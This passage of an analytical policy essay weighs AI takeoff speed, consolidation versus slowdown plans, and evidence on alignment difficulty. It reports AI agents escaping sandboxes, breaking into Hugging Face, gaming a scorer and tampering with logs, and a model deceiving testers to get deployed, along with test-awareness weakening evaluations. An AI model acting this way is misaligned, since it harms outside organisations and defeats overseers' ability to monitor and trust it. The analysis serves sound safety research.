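In other words, developers have to fit infinitely many rounds into a limited time, and the improvements from those rounds must add up without limit. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI doubles the speed of computers, which lets it double their speed again in half the time. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then 6 months, and so on, and computers become infinitely fast after 4 years. But if no doubling can take less than 3 months, only five fit into those 4 years, and computers end up 32 times faster.

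A minimum generation time also limits how far behind a rival can fall. If every round takes at least 3 months, a project with a 7-month lead can be at most three rounds ahead, although each round might bring a large improvement. Takeoff can also be dangerous without approaching infinity. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They multiply three quantities:

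- how much algorithms improve in response to research effort, which they set at about 1
- how much each index point of AI capability adds to research effort
- how many index points better algorithms add, which is the 6.5 used above

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent version of Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points of progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each point added about 9%, and the product is 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the engineers would have needed to become about 12 times as productive.

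The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would make the true product even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, though they have almost no direct evidence on it.

Their result is compatible with the 50% estimate for software, because Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen once AI did all the software research. AI can also speed up progress a lot without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave 8%.

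*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that share their improvements, and finds that progress can become self-amplifying across the group even if it isn't within any one of them. A merger would let researchers share discoveries they had kept secret from competitors, so it could start a faster takeoff. The project would then have to use some of its extra lead to control that takeoff.

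Anthropic has reported the clearest recent sign that AI is taking over AI research. In September 2026, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but Raj notes that it isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the measure is a prototype based on internal records such as Slack messages.

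In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed. If the 26% of work that AI leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. People still have to check what the AI produces, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic nevertheless thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, because it has seen no sign of flattening.

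Better measurements might not settle the question in time. Ord shows that a short period of growth can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. Small differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes, and today's measures of AI capability are rough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up.

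A government that plans to consolidate only if takeoff turns out to be fast may not have time to do it. If it needs a year to pass a law and merge the companies, and takeoff lasts six months, it has to start at least six months before takeoff begins. It would then be concentrating power before it knew whether it needed the extra time.

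## Ways to buy time without a single project

A government that doesn't want to concentrate power before it has to can try to slow AI development in other ways, such as a treaty or a law. Only the time that consolidation would add beyond these measures counts in its favor. If they would delay development just as long, merging the developers would add the danger of a power grab without gaining any time.

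In the earlier example, merging a country's developers raises the usable lead from 3 months to 7 by removing the nearest domestic rival. A law that made every developer in the country pause together would also raise it to 7 months, because the domestic rival couldn't use the pause to overtake the leader. If alignment needs about 6 months of work, the merger and the law would each raise the chance of success from 24% to 56%.

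So a merger does better only if the law works badly. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a company has stopped a large training run, because such runs use a lot of chips and electricity. They would find it much harder to tell whether the company is using the pause for serious alignment research. At levels 1 to 3 of the difficulty scale, a regulator could name the methods that companies must use. From level 4 upward the methods are experimental, and a company could appear to comply without doing serious work. Suppose companies under a legal pause put only half of the 4 extra months into useful safety work. Their chance of success is then 43%, and a merger whose leaders used all the time would add the other 13 points.

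The difficulty levels in this table are rough judgements about where each option's delay would be both useful and worth its cost.

| Option | Possible delay | Who ends up in control | Enforcement | Levels it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown | About ten years | The American and Chinese governments, with other countries and dozens of companies | Chip tracking, inspections and threats against datacentres | 4–8 |
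| National rules for all developers | Up to the lead over foreign rivals, or more if they slow down too | Companies, under a regulator | Audits and penalties | 1–5 |
| Voluntary pacing | Weeks or a few months | Companies | Reputation and outside evaluators | 1–3 |
| One body for pre-training | About the same as a national merger | The body, with companies selling its models | A ban on other large training runs | 4–6 |
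| Private companies open to investors worldwide | Little by itself | Shareholders and the host government | Company and property law | 1–3 |
| Moratorium | As long as it holds | The governments that police it | Chip tracking and a ban on training and research | 8–10 |

### Plan A: a slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses a year-by-year scenario to lay out a detailed plan for a long delay without a single project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without that agreement, AI would take over AI research completely in 2030, and superintelligence would soon follow. The six authors call this plan "Plan A" and stress that they are recommending it, not predicting it.

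The agreement starts with chips because they are harder to hide than software. A few factories make them, and the largest datacentres are visible from space. Under the plan in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies first declare their large chip purchases and sales, beginning with buyers of the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Analysts from many countries compare the declarations, and each side inspects the other's sites. Existing models keep running, but all new training stops while the two sides install devices in each other's datacentres to detect training. After a year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

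Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

- Developers slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety.
- They make almost all AI research public, although what people do with the finished models stays private.
- Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier.
- Progress comes from bigger datacentres more than from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a datacentre but can't recall an algorithm that has leaked.

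By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field. Developers then stop making it more capable for about five years while researchers work on alignment.

Making research public weakens the race without a merger, because a company has less reason to cut corners for a discovery that its rivals will be able to copy. Competitors and outside auditors can also see how each company trains its models, which makes it hard to give a model a secret loyalty.

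The United States builds its new datacentres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army, and China builds its own in Canada, so each can threaten the other's computing power if one side breaks the agreement. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese datacentres, and China would destroy them first to keep the United States from getting the chips. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

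The threat is less convincing against small violations. In the scenario, AI and robots do about 85% of the economy's work by 2035, so a government that set off this exchange would badly damage its own economy. A country that cheated a little at a time might reasonably expect to get away with it.

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared Plan A with other responses the United States might choose in 2029. Hamamoto reports his median estimates:

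| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotaging China's AI development | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading developer slows down by itself | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
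| D: racing | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Plan B is the closest to consolidation. In its scenario, the government merges the major American developers into one project that ultimately answers to the president, and holds China back with cyberattacks and physical sabotage. This raises the chance of avoiding AI takeover from 25% in a race to 50%. But domestic regulation raises it to 45% without a merger or sabotage, and offers the same chance of a great future as Plan B.

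Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The comparison also defines Plan B by its sabotage and doesn't include a project that merges the American developers but leaves China alone, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 5 points comes from the merger.

The five authors who gave their own estimates disagree much more about a race than about Plan A. They put the chance of avoiding takeover anywhere from 10% to 55% in a race, but only from 70% to 81% under Plan A. If much of that disagreement is about how hard alignment is, a long delay works fairly well whoever is right. Greenblatt (2025) had earlier estimated that similar plans would buy about 10 years with strong international cooperation, 1 to 3 years with a lead secured by the US government, and 2 to 9 months if a leading company used up its own lead.

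The difference matters most when alignment is hard. In the 60-month case, the chance of success is 1.6% with 7 months, 76% with ten years, and 84% with 160 months (a little over 13 years). No plausible lead over a rival could raise the chance this much.

### Whether the deal would last

Those figures assume that the agreement holds. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's own analysis gives it a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If researchers get only five years when that happens, they have a 50% chance of success in the 60-month case. The overall chance then falls from 76% to 63%, still far above 1.6%.

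If the deal collapsed, the world could end up in a worse race than today's. Dozens of companies would have reached the frontier by then, so the leader might have almost no usable lead. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander presents the plan as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals, and he also recognizes that going too slowly could make the deal fall apart. Hamamoto reports that Alexander points to the nuclear treaties START and New START, which lasted for decades before Russia and the United States lost them, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which barely survived two years.

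Hidden chips are another limit on the plan. Alexander puts the share that might escape tracking at about 1.5%, and by the plan's estimate, a cheat would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage. That time would shrink if honest developers' published algorithms improved faster than expected, because the cheat could use them too. The plan tries to prevent this by steering research away from algorithms, but a company might still look for better ones to use them first.

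Plan A also leaves a lot of power with two governments. The United States would get 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China 20%, and all other countries 45%. Neither government would have a majority, which is better than one national project winning a race, but together they could overrule everyone else.

The most common objection to Plan A is that it won't happen. Plan A puts its own chances at 3% to 15%. Friedman thinks a scenario meant to test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy depends on, and Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale about world leaders setting self-interest aside. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that people who think it won't happen should start working on an alternative.

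Consolidation isn't clearly more realistic, since the authors give Plan B only an 8% to 15% chance. Larsen (2026) also writes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth, so consolidation may have difficulties that haven't come to light.

### Slowing the American developers first

The United States could begin without China. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that domestic regulation might in practice come before an international deal, and offered four tentative options, which Hamamoto lists:

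- a temporary halt to making the most capable models better, including models that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers, perhaps 70%, and for safety work that outsiders can see, perhaps 25%
- a limit on which models may automate AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months ago
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

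If a government adopted both suggested minimums, companies would have 5% of their computing power left for everything else, including capability research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, suggested a milder version to a Senate subcommittee in September. He cited estimates that leading developers use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting this to about 10%.

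The nine-month rule would limit takeoff speed directly, because no model could help build its successor until nine months after its own training ended. Five rounds of AI improving AI would take at least 45 months.

Chinese developers wouldn't have to obey any of these rules, so the American lead over them still limits how much time the rules can buy. But the rules might also slow China, because its developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal. This works only as long as China depends on American progress, and a long American pause would encourage China to end that dependence.

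Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would rather prepare now and slow down only if necessary. Under their plan, the government would define in advance the point at which automated AI research became severely dangerous. Developers who passed that point would have to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm. They worry that a new regulator might concentrate power in a few companies, for instance by writing rules that only the largest could afford to follow.

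### Agreements between companies

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to deliberately pace the development of automated AI, rather than asking their employers to stop alone.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

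Evaluators could help companies trust an agreement to slow down, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* keep going partly because they can't see whether their rivals have stopped, and an evaluator inside each company could report whether a training run had ended. The arrangement would fail if companies could choose friendly evaluators or keep their most important work away from them.

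The internal controls, audits and board oversight in the White House accord are also forms of checking, and none limits how fast a company may develop AI. A company that ignored the voluntary accord would mainly risk embarrassment. Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law when Tam wrote it.

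Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking antitrust law, which generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A promise to delay the next model looks a lot like such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety.

Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, but a broad one could be dangerous. The companies would still compete on price and quality if the exemption covered only training pauses and shared safety tests. But if it covered anything they described as a safety measure, they could agree on prices or shut out newcomers, and the country would have something close to a merged developer without public control. A government could avoid most of this problem by ordering the pause itself, since the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

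An exemption wouldn't make the companies keep their promises either. Whichever company broke the agreement first would gain the most, and the temptation to break it would grow as AI neared the point where a small lead could become decisive. Voluntary pacing is therefore most useful for short delays, or for trying out methods that a law could later require.

### Centralising only part of the work

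A government could also centralise only pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data before later training shapes its behaviour. A single body would pre-train models, test them for catastrophic dangers, and do only the further training those two jobs required. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products from them and compete for customers.

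This could buy as much time as a national merger, because no domestic rival would be allowed to pre-train a more powerful model. The central body would also have less power than a full national project, because it couldn't charge monopoly prices or choose how people used the technology.

But the central body would still have every model before anyone else, along with AI agents that can do AI research, so safeguards against a power grab would be as hard to maintain as in any other single project.

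The race might also move to later stages of training. The large run that OpenAI put on hold in August was reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. If companies can make a model much more capable at that stage, competition among five of them could restart the race. The central body would have to take over that work too, or the government would have to limit it.

A lighter option is central approval, under which companies would keep doing all their own training but need a government licence for any run above a certain size. The government could slow every company at once by refusing licences until safety tests improved, without owning any models. Licensing suits alignment problems that the tests can detect. At level 6 or above, a company might get a licence because its previous model passed the tests, and then train a deceptive one.

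The power to refuse a licence is also easy to abuse. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an administration that controlled training runs could have threatened to stop the company's next model. An independent agency whose decisions companies could challenge in court would be safer, though slower. A size limit would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

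American policy in mid-2026 was moving towards checks on releases instead. *Free to Build* (2026) describes a draft bill that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years while letting them regulate its use. An executive order in June asked companies to voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release. Officials had considered 90 days but dropped the idea after lobbying. Even a compulsory review of this kind would add little time for alignment work, because a company could keep using the model internally while it waited, including to build the next one.

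### Private AGI open to investors everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading power through ownership. One or more private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Rival powers such as China could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, which might put datacentres in several countries to make seizure harder.

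Bostrom thinks existing property law may be sturdier than an institution invented for AGI, and that wide ownership would be fairer than a national project. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and would have no stake in an American government project. He estimates that such a project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of shares worldwide. A coefficient of 0 means perfect equality, and 1 means that one person owns everything.

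This ownership structure buys time mainly by making rivals less desperate. A country that would profit from an American company's success has less reason to race against it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this lower enmity would let the leader take more safety precautions. The host government could also order a company to stop until it met safety standards. But shareholders want profits, and the ownership structure itself doesn't make a company wait.

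Bostrom doesn't say whether his model should have one company or several. With one company, the government could subsidize it, restrict its competitors' access to chips, and waive antitrust enforcement so that it could buy those competitors. That would consolidate development under a company owned by shareholders instead of under a ministry. With several companies, the model is close to the present situation, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November moved the United States a little closer to it.

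Owning shares may not bring much control. In Bostrom's illustration, founders and other key parties could receive shares that carry 1,000 votes each. If those made up 1% of all shares and the rest carried one vote each, their owners would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be spread widely, but a company could choose otherwise. A government might also break its promise not to seize an AGI company within its borders, just when seizing it would be worth most.

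This approach therefore works best in a world where alignment is easy and the main worry is who controls obedient AI. It could be combined with any of the rules that slow development.

### Stopping altogether

From level 8 upward, even a few extra years may not be enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects alignment to be very hard, has proposed an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. MIRI argues that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, and that a halt is the only acceptable response to the risk of AI takeover. A halt would also reduce other dangers, including misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states, so people could support it without sharing MIRI's view of alignment.

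The AI Futures Project's "Plan S", as Hamamoto recounts it, sketches how a halt might work. A new American president seeks a worldwide ban and China agrees. Governments track most AI chips and check that nobody is using them for large training runs. They also ban research into better algorithms. People can keep using existing models, and usage roughly doubles because chips previously used for training can now run those models. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power and every advanced chip factory.

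Under a ban on AI research, secret projects would continue, but the field would become as disreputable as human cloning, and progress would slow to a tenth of its former pace or less. At a tenth of the pace, ten years of the ban would still allow a year's worth of progress.

Plan A is sympathetic to a complete ban and says it might be better than its own proposal. A ban is simpler, so regulators are less likely to get it wrong. Plan A still recommends its own proposal because it expects a ban to collapse within about a decade. Researchers would have had no stronger systems to study during the ban, so by the time the race resumed they would have made less progress on alignment than under Plan A. This objection is strong at levels 4 to 7, where much of the work is experiments on advanced systems. It is weaker at levels 8 and 9, where the answer has to come from theory or a new kind of AI.

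Chip production could make a temporary halt backfire. If factories kept expanding and chips kept improving, the world would have much more computing power when the halt ended, and takeoff could be faster than it would have been without the halt. A government that expected the halt to fail eventually would want to limit chip production too, at a high cost to everyone who uses chips for something else.

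A halt also gives power to whoever enforces it. Inspectors would need access to datacentres and factories around the world, and a ban on research would require governments to monitor what some scientists write and discuss. The governments enforcing the halt would be in the best position to run a secret project. A world authority strong enough to stop every rival could then become the single AGI project that the halt was meant to avoid. Having the major powers inspect each other would reduce this risk, but any of them could end the inspections.

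Governments have restrained dangerous technologies before, with more success against human cloning than against nuclear weapons. AI is harder to restrain than cloning because it already provides a great deal of money and military power. Demand for a halt would probably arise only after strong evidence that alignment was failing, and governments could act on that evidence faster if they were already tracking chips and inspecting training runs. To secure a halt, a government running a national project to beat its rivals would first have to persuade them that it no longer wanted to win.

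## What recent evidence says about alignment difficulty

As of December 2026, the evidence about alignment difficulty is mixed. On Anthropic's own tests, its newest models break their limits far less often than those it released in June. But over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's newest models are also the most likely to suspect that they are in a test.

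A finding is evidence about alignment difficulty only if it would be more likely at some levels of the ten-level scale than at others. Open rule-breaking counts against level 1, where models behave sensibly without special care, but it could happen at any higher level. Good behaviour in an ordinary test barely counts against level 6, where a system hides its goal. Tests on today's models are only indirect evidence about the more powerful AI that the scale describes.

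### Why Anthropic's rating went from "very low" to "low"

Much of the evidence for easy alignment comes from the developers themselves. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether misaligned actions by Anthropic's models could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low, though not fully negligible.

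On 24 July 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which had already received that rating, and showed no new worrying traits. On 22 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the risk one step higher, at "low".

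Anthropic's rating got worse while its models' test scores improved, because the company had less confidence in its overall picture. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit that runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. The rating had already changed in August, as Axios reported at the time in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic published the first of those disclosures on 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card.

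The two labels are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document.

Neither label measures how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its rating with eight claims. One is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another is that the models probably lack a strong ability to do harm covertly, and others are about safeguards that would limit the damage. A badly misaligned model could therefore still get a low rating if it couldn't hide its actions.

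If Anthropic is right that its models have no severe hidden misalignment, levels 6 and 7 become somewhat less likely, because at those levels hidden goals might already have begun to appear. Level 8 becomes hardly any less likely, because at that level the trouble starts with a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale".

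Anthropic has an obvious interest in a good rating, although it has also published things that make it look bad. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credits the company with revealing alarming information it could have withheld. Outside checks have been limited. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the August argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers working only from a company's report can catch bad reasoning but not a fault in the model that the company's own tests missed.

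*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises an earlier "very low" rating. It argues that Anthropic was more reassuring than its evidence justified, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. One weakness in that evidence is that very similar AI models judged the results and may have shared blind spots.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, kept the "low" rating. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model has stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, which weakens several of the eight claims, but Anthropic thinks it had more than enough support for its conclusion. Zvi tentatively agrees with the rating but worries that if Anthropic describes each model as a small change from the last, it may keep using the same argument after it has stopped being credible.

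### A failure that became much rarer

The best recent evidence that developers can fix misbehaviour comes from Anthropic's tests of whether a model will leave its sandbox, the isolated environment where it is supposed to work. The company weakened the sandbox and gave its models more than 1,800 tasks. Most tasks were impossible to complete without escaping, so a well-behaved model had to accept failing them.

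Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used files or credentials from outside:

| Model | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5 came out in June, so the rate fell by more than 90% in about five months while the models became more capable. One would expect this at levels 1 to 3, and it fits the study in which automated researchers reduced ten known kinds of bad behaviour. One would also expect it at level 4 or 5 if better oversight caused the improvement.

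Mythos 5.2 still left the sandbox in more than 50 tasks. And Anthropic knew which failure it was looking for, so the result doesn't show that the company could fix a failure it hadn't thought of. A model might also have learned to behave well in this kind of test without becoming more likely to stay within limits elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious evidence against easy alignment comes from cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

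Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

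Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents found within four hours a universal way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

In some ways this was an easy-level failure on a large scale. The agents were pursuing a better score, a goal that ordinary training could have encouraged by accident. They also left a huge written record. A level 6 system with a secret long-term plan probably wouldn't discuss it with a thousand other agents where investigators could read it.

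But tampering with logs makes sense only if the agents expected someone to check the logs. Such tampering is close to a level 4 or 5 failure, where a system misbehaves when it expects to get away with it. In 2024, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* noted that nobody had yet seen such a failure outside an experiment. The incident is a plausible first example because the targets were real, although it happened during a test.

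OpenAI was also slow to notice its agents' probable role, and visible failures are easier to fix only if someone is looking for them. The attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

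At least one agent refused to take part because it thought another agent's activity was malicious. A reader quotes its reasoning in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. If that agent ran on the same model as the others, the model could recognise the wrongdoing, but this usually didn't stop it from taking part.

The incident therefore counts strongly against level 1, somewhat against levels 2 and 3, and in favour of levels 4 and 5. It provides little evidence about higher levels. This reading is uncertain because six days is a short time to study 1,200 agents. Another commenter criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access and wanted investigators to be as independent as the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

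### Anthropic's break-ins and the shelved OpenAI model

Anthropic's own incidents are easier to explain without assuming that Claude had bad goals. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems during tests that one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. If Claude believed its instructions, it would have thought its targets were simulated, and we could infer little about its goals from the mistake.

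Anthropic looked for similar cases in about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring evidence that such incidents are rare, but four in 481 million isn't a failure rate, because many of the transcripts would have given Claude no opportunity to act similarly. The search also relied on Claude to assess its own behavior.

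A test by the UK's AI Security Institute is harder to explain away, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, even if the runs were independent. A defender of the view that alignment is easy could argue that Mythos 5 was overeager in pursuing its assigned task, as a level 2 or 3 system might be, and that later models did much better in the sandbox tests.

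In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack two months before it shelved the model, so it had strong reason to be working on this problem. The continued failure makes it less likely that a quick patch is all alignment needs.

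On the other hand, the tests caught the problem before the release, which is more likely if alignment difficulty is at levels 1 to 5 than at level 6. It would help to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra failed and how OpenAI had trained it. If its training had accidentally rewarded overstepping, the fix might be simple. If OpenAI had already tried its best methods, the result would be stronger evidence that alignment is at least moderately hard.

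### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests are less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. An early example came in September 2024, when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to put one goal above everything else. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* reports that the model decided to give the answer its testers wanted so that they would deploy it and it could then pursue its real goal. The researchers had set up the conflict, so the test showed that such behaviour was possible, but not that it would arise by itself.

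Apollo and OpenAI later tried to train models not to act covertly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 to consider rules against covert action before it acted. Its rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model doesn't think it is being tested.

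The same problem affects the sandbox results. Help Net Security reports that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. This model also had the lowest escape rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

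A model's suspicion that it is being tested isn't by itself evidence of deception, because tests often look artificial and a clever, honest model would notice. Such suspicion could arise at any level of alignment difficulty, so its main effect is to weaken the evidence from good behaviour in tests.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed leading models in high-stakes simulations, where some secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling is particularly relevant to AGI projects that plan to use AI to check other AI. These are case studies, though, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models would do such things in real use.

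### How aligned and deceptive models can look the same

Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be aligned or only pretending to be. If a pretending model could recognise every test, it would pass them all, just as an aligned model would. The probability that the model is aligned would therefore stay at 50% however many tests it passed.

Now suppose the model can't distinguish the tests from real use. An aligned model misbehaves in 1% of them and a pretending one in 20%. Ten clean results multiply the odds that it is aligned by

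(0.99 / 0.80)¹⁰ ≈ 8.4

and the probability rises from 50% to 89%. But a patient level 6 system might wait for a rare opportunity. If it misbehaved in only 2% of the tests, ten clean results would raise the probability to just 53%.

Failures are also ambiguous. A model that cheats may have learned to do so from a badly designed training task, which is a level 2 problem, or it may be good at working out when cheating is advantageous, which is closer to level 4. Developers could stop the first kind of cheating by fixing the task. Punishing the second kind when they catch it might teach the model to hide it better.

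### Tests that could tell them apart

METR has asked for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents like the one at Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They could also use AI classifiers to search the training data and find out how often similar incidents had happened during training.

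A stronger test would be an ablation experiment, in which researchers remove the suspicious part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. If it did, poor training would be the likely cause and levels 1 to 3 would look more plausible. If the model still cheated, or cheated only when it expected no one to notice, levels 4 and above would look more plausible. However, retraining a leading model is expensive, and a smaller model may not behave the same way.

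Researchers can test whether a model is aligned or only pretending to be by changing what it believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. They might make a test more realistic, or use interpretability tools to suppress the internal signals that appear when the model suspects it is being tested. An aligned model should behave much as before, while a pretending one should behave worse. Suppressing these signals could also disrupt other parts of the model, so researchers would have to check that suppressing unrelated signals didn't have the same effect.

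Another approach is to give a model a hidden goal and ask auditors who don't know about it to find it. If they usually succeed, their failure to find a hidden goal in an ordinary model is stronger evidence that it has none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* draws on the company's experience with adversarially designed training, but concludes from this line of evidence only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". A goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that developed naturally.

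None of these tests can rule out level 8, because the jump in ability might come with the next model. Level 8 would become less likely if one method kept working over several generations, especially if each model was much more capable than the last.

### What experts think

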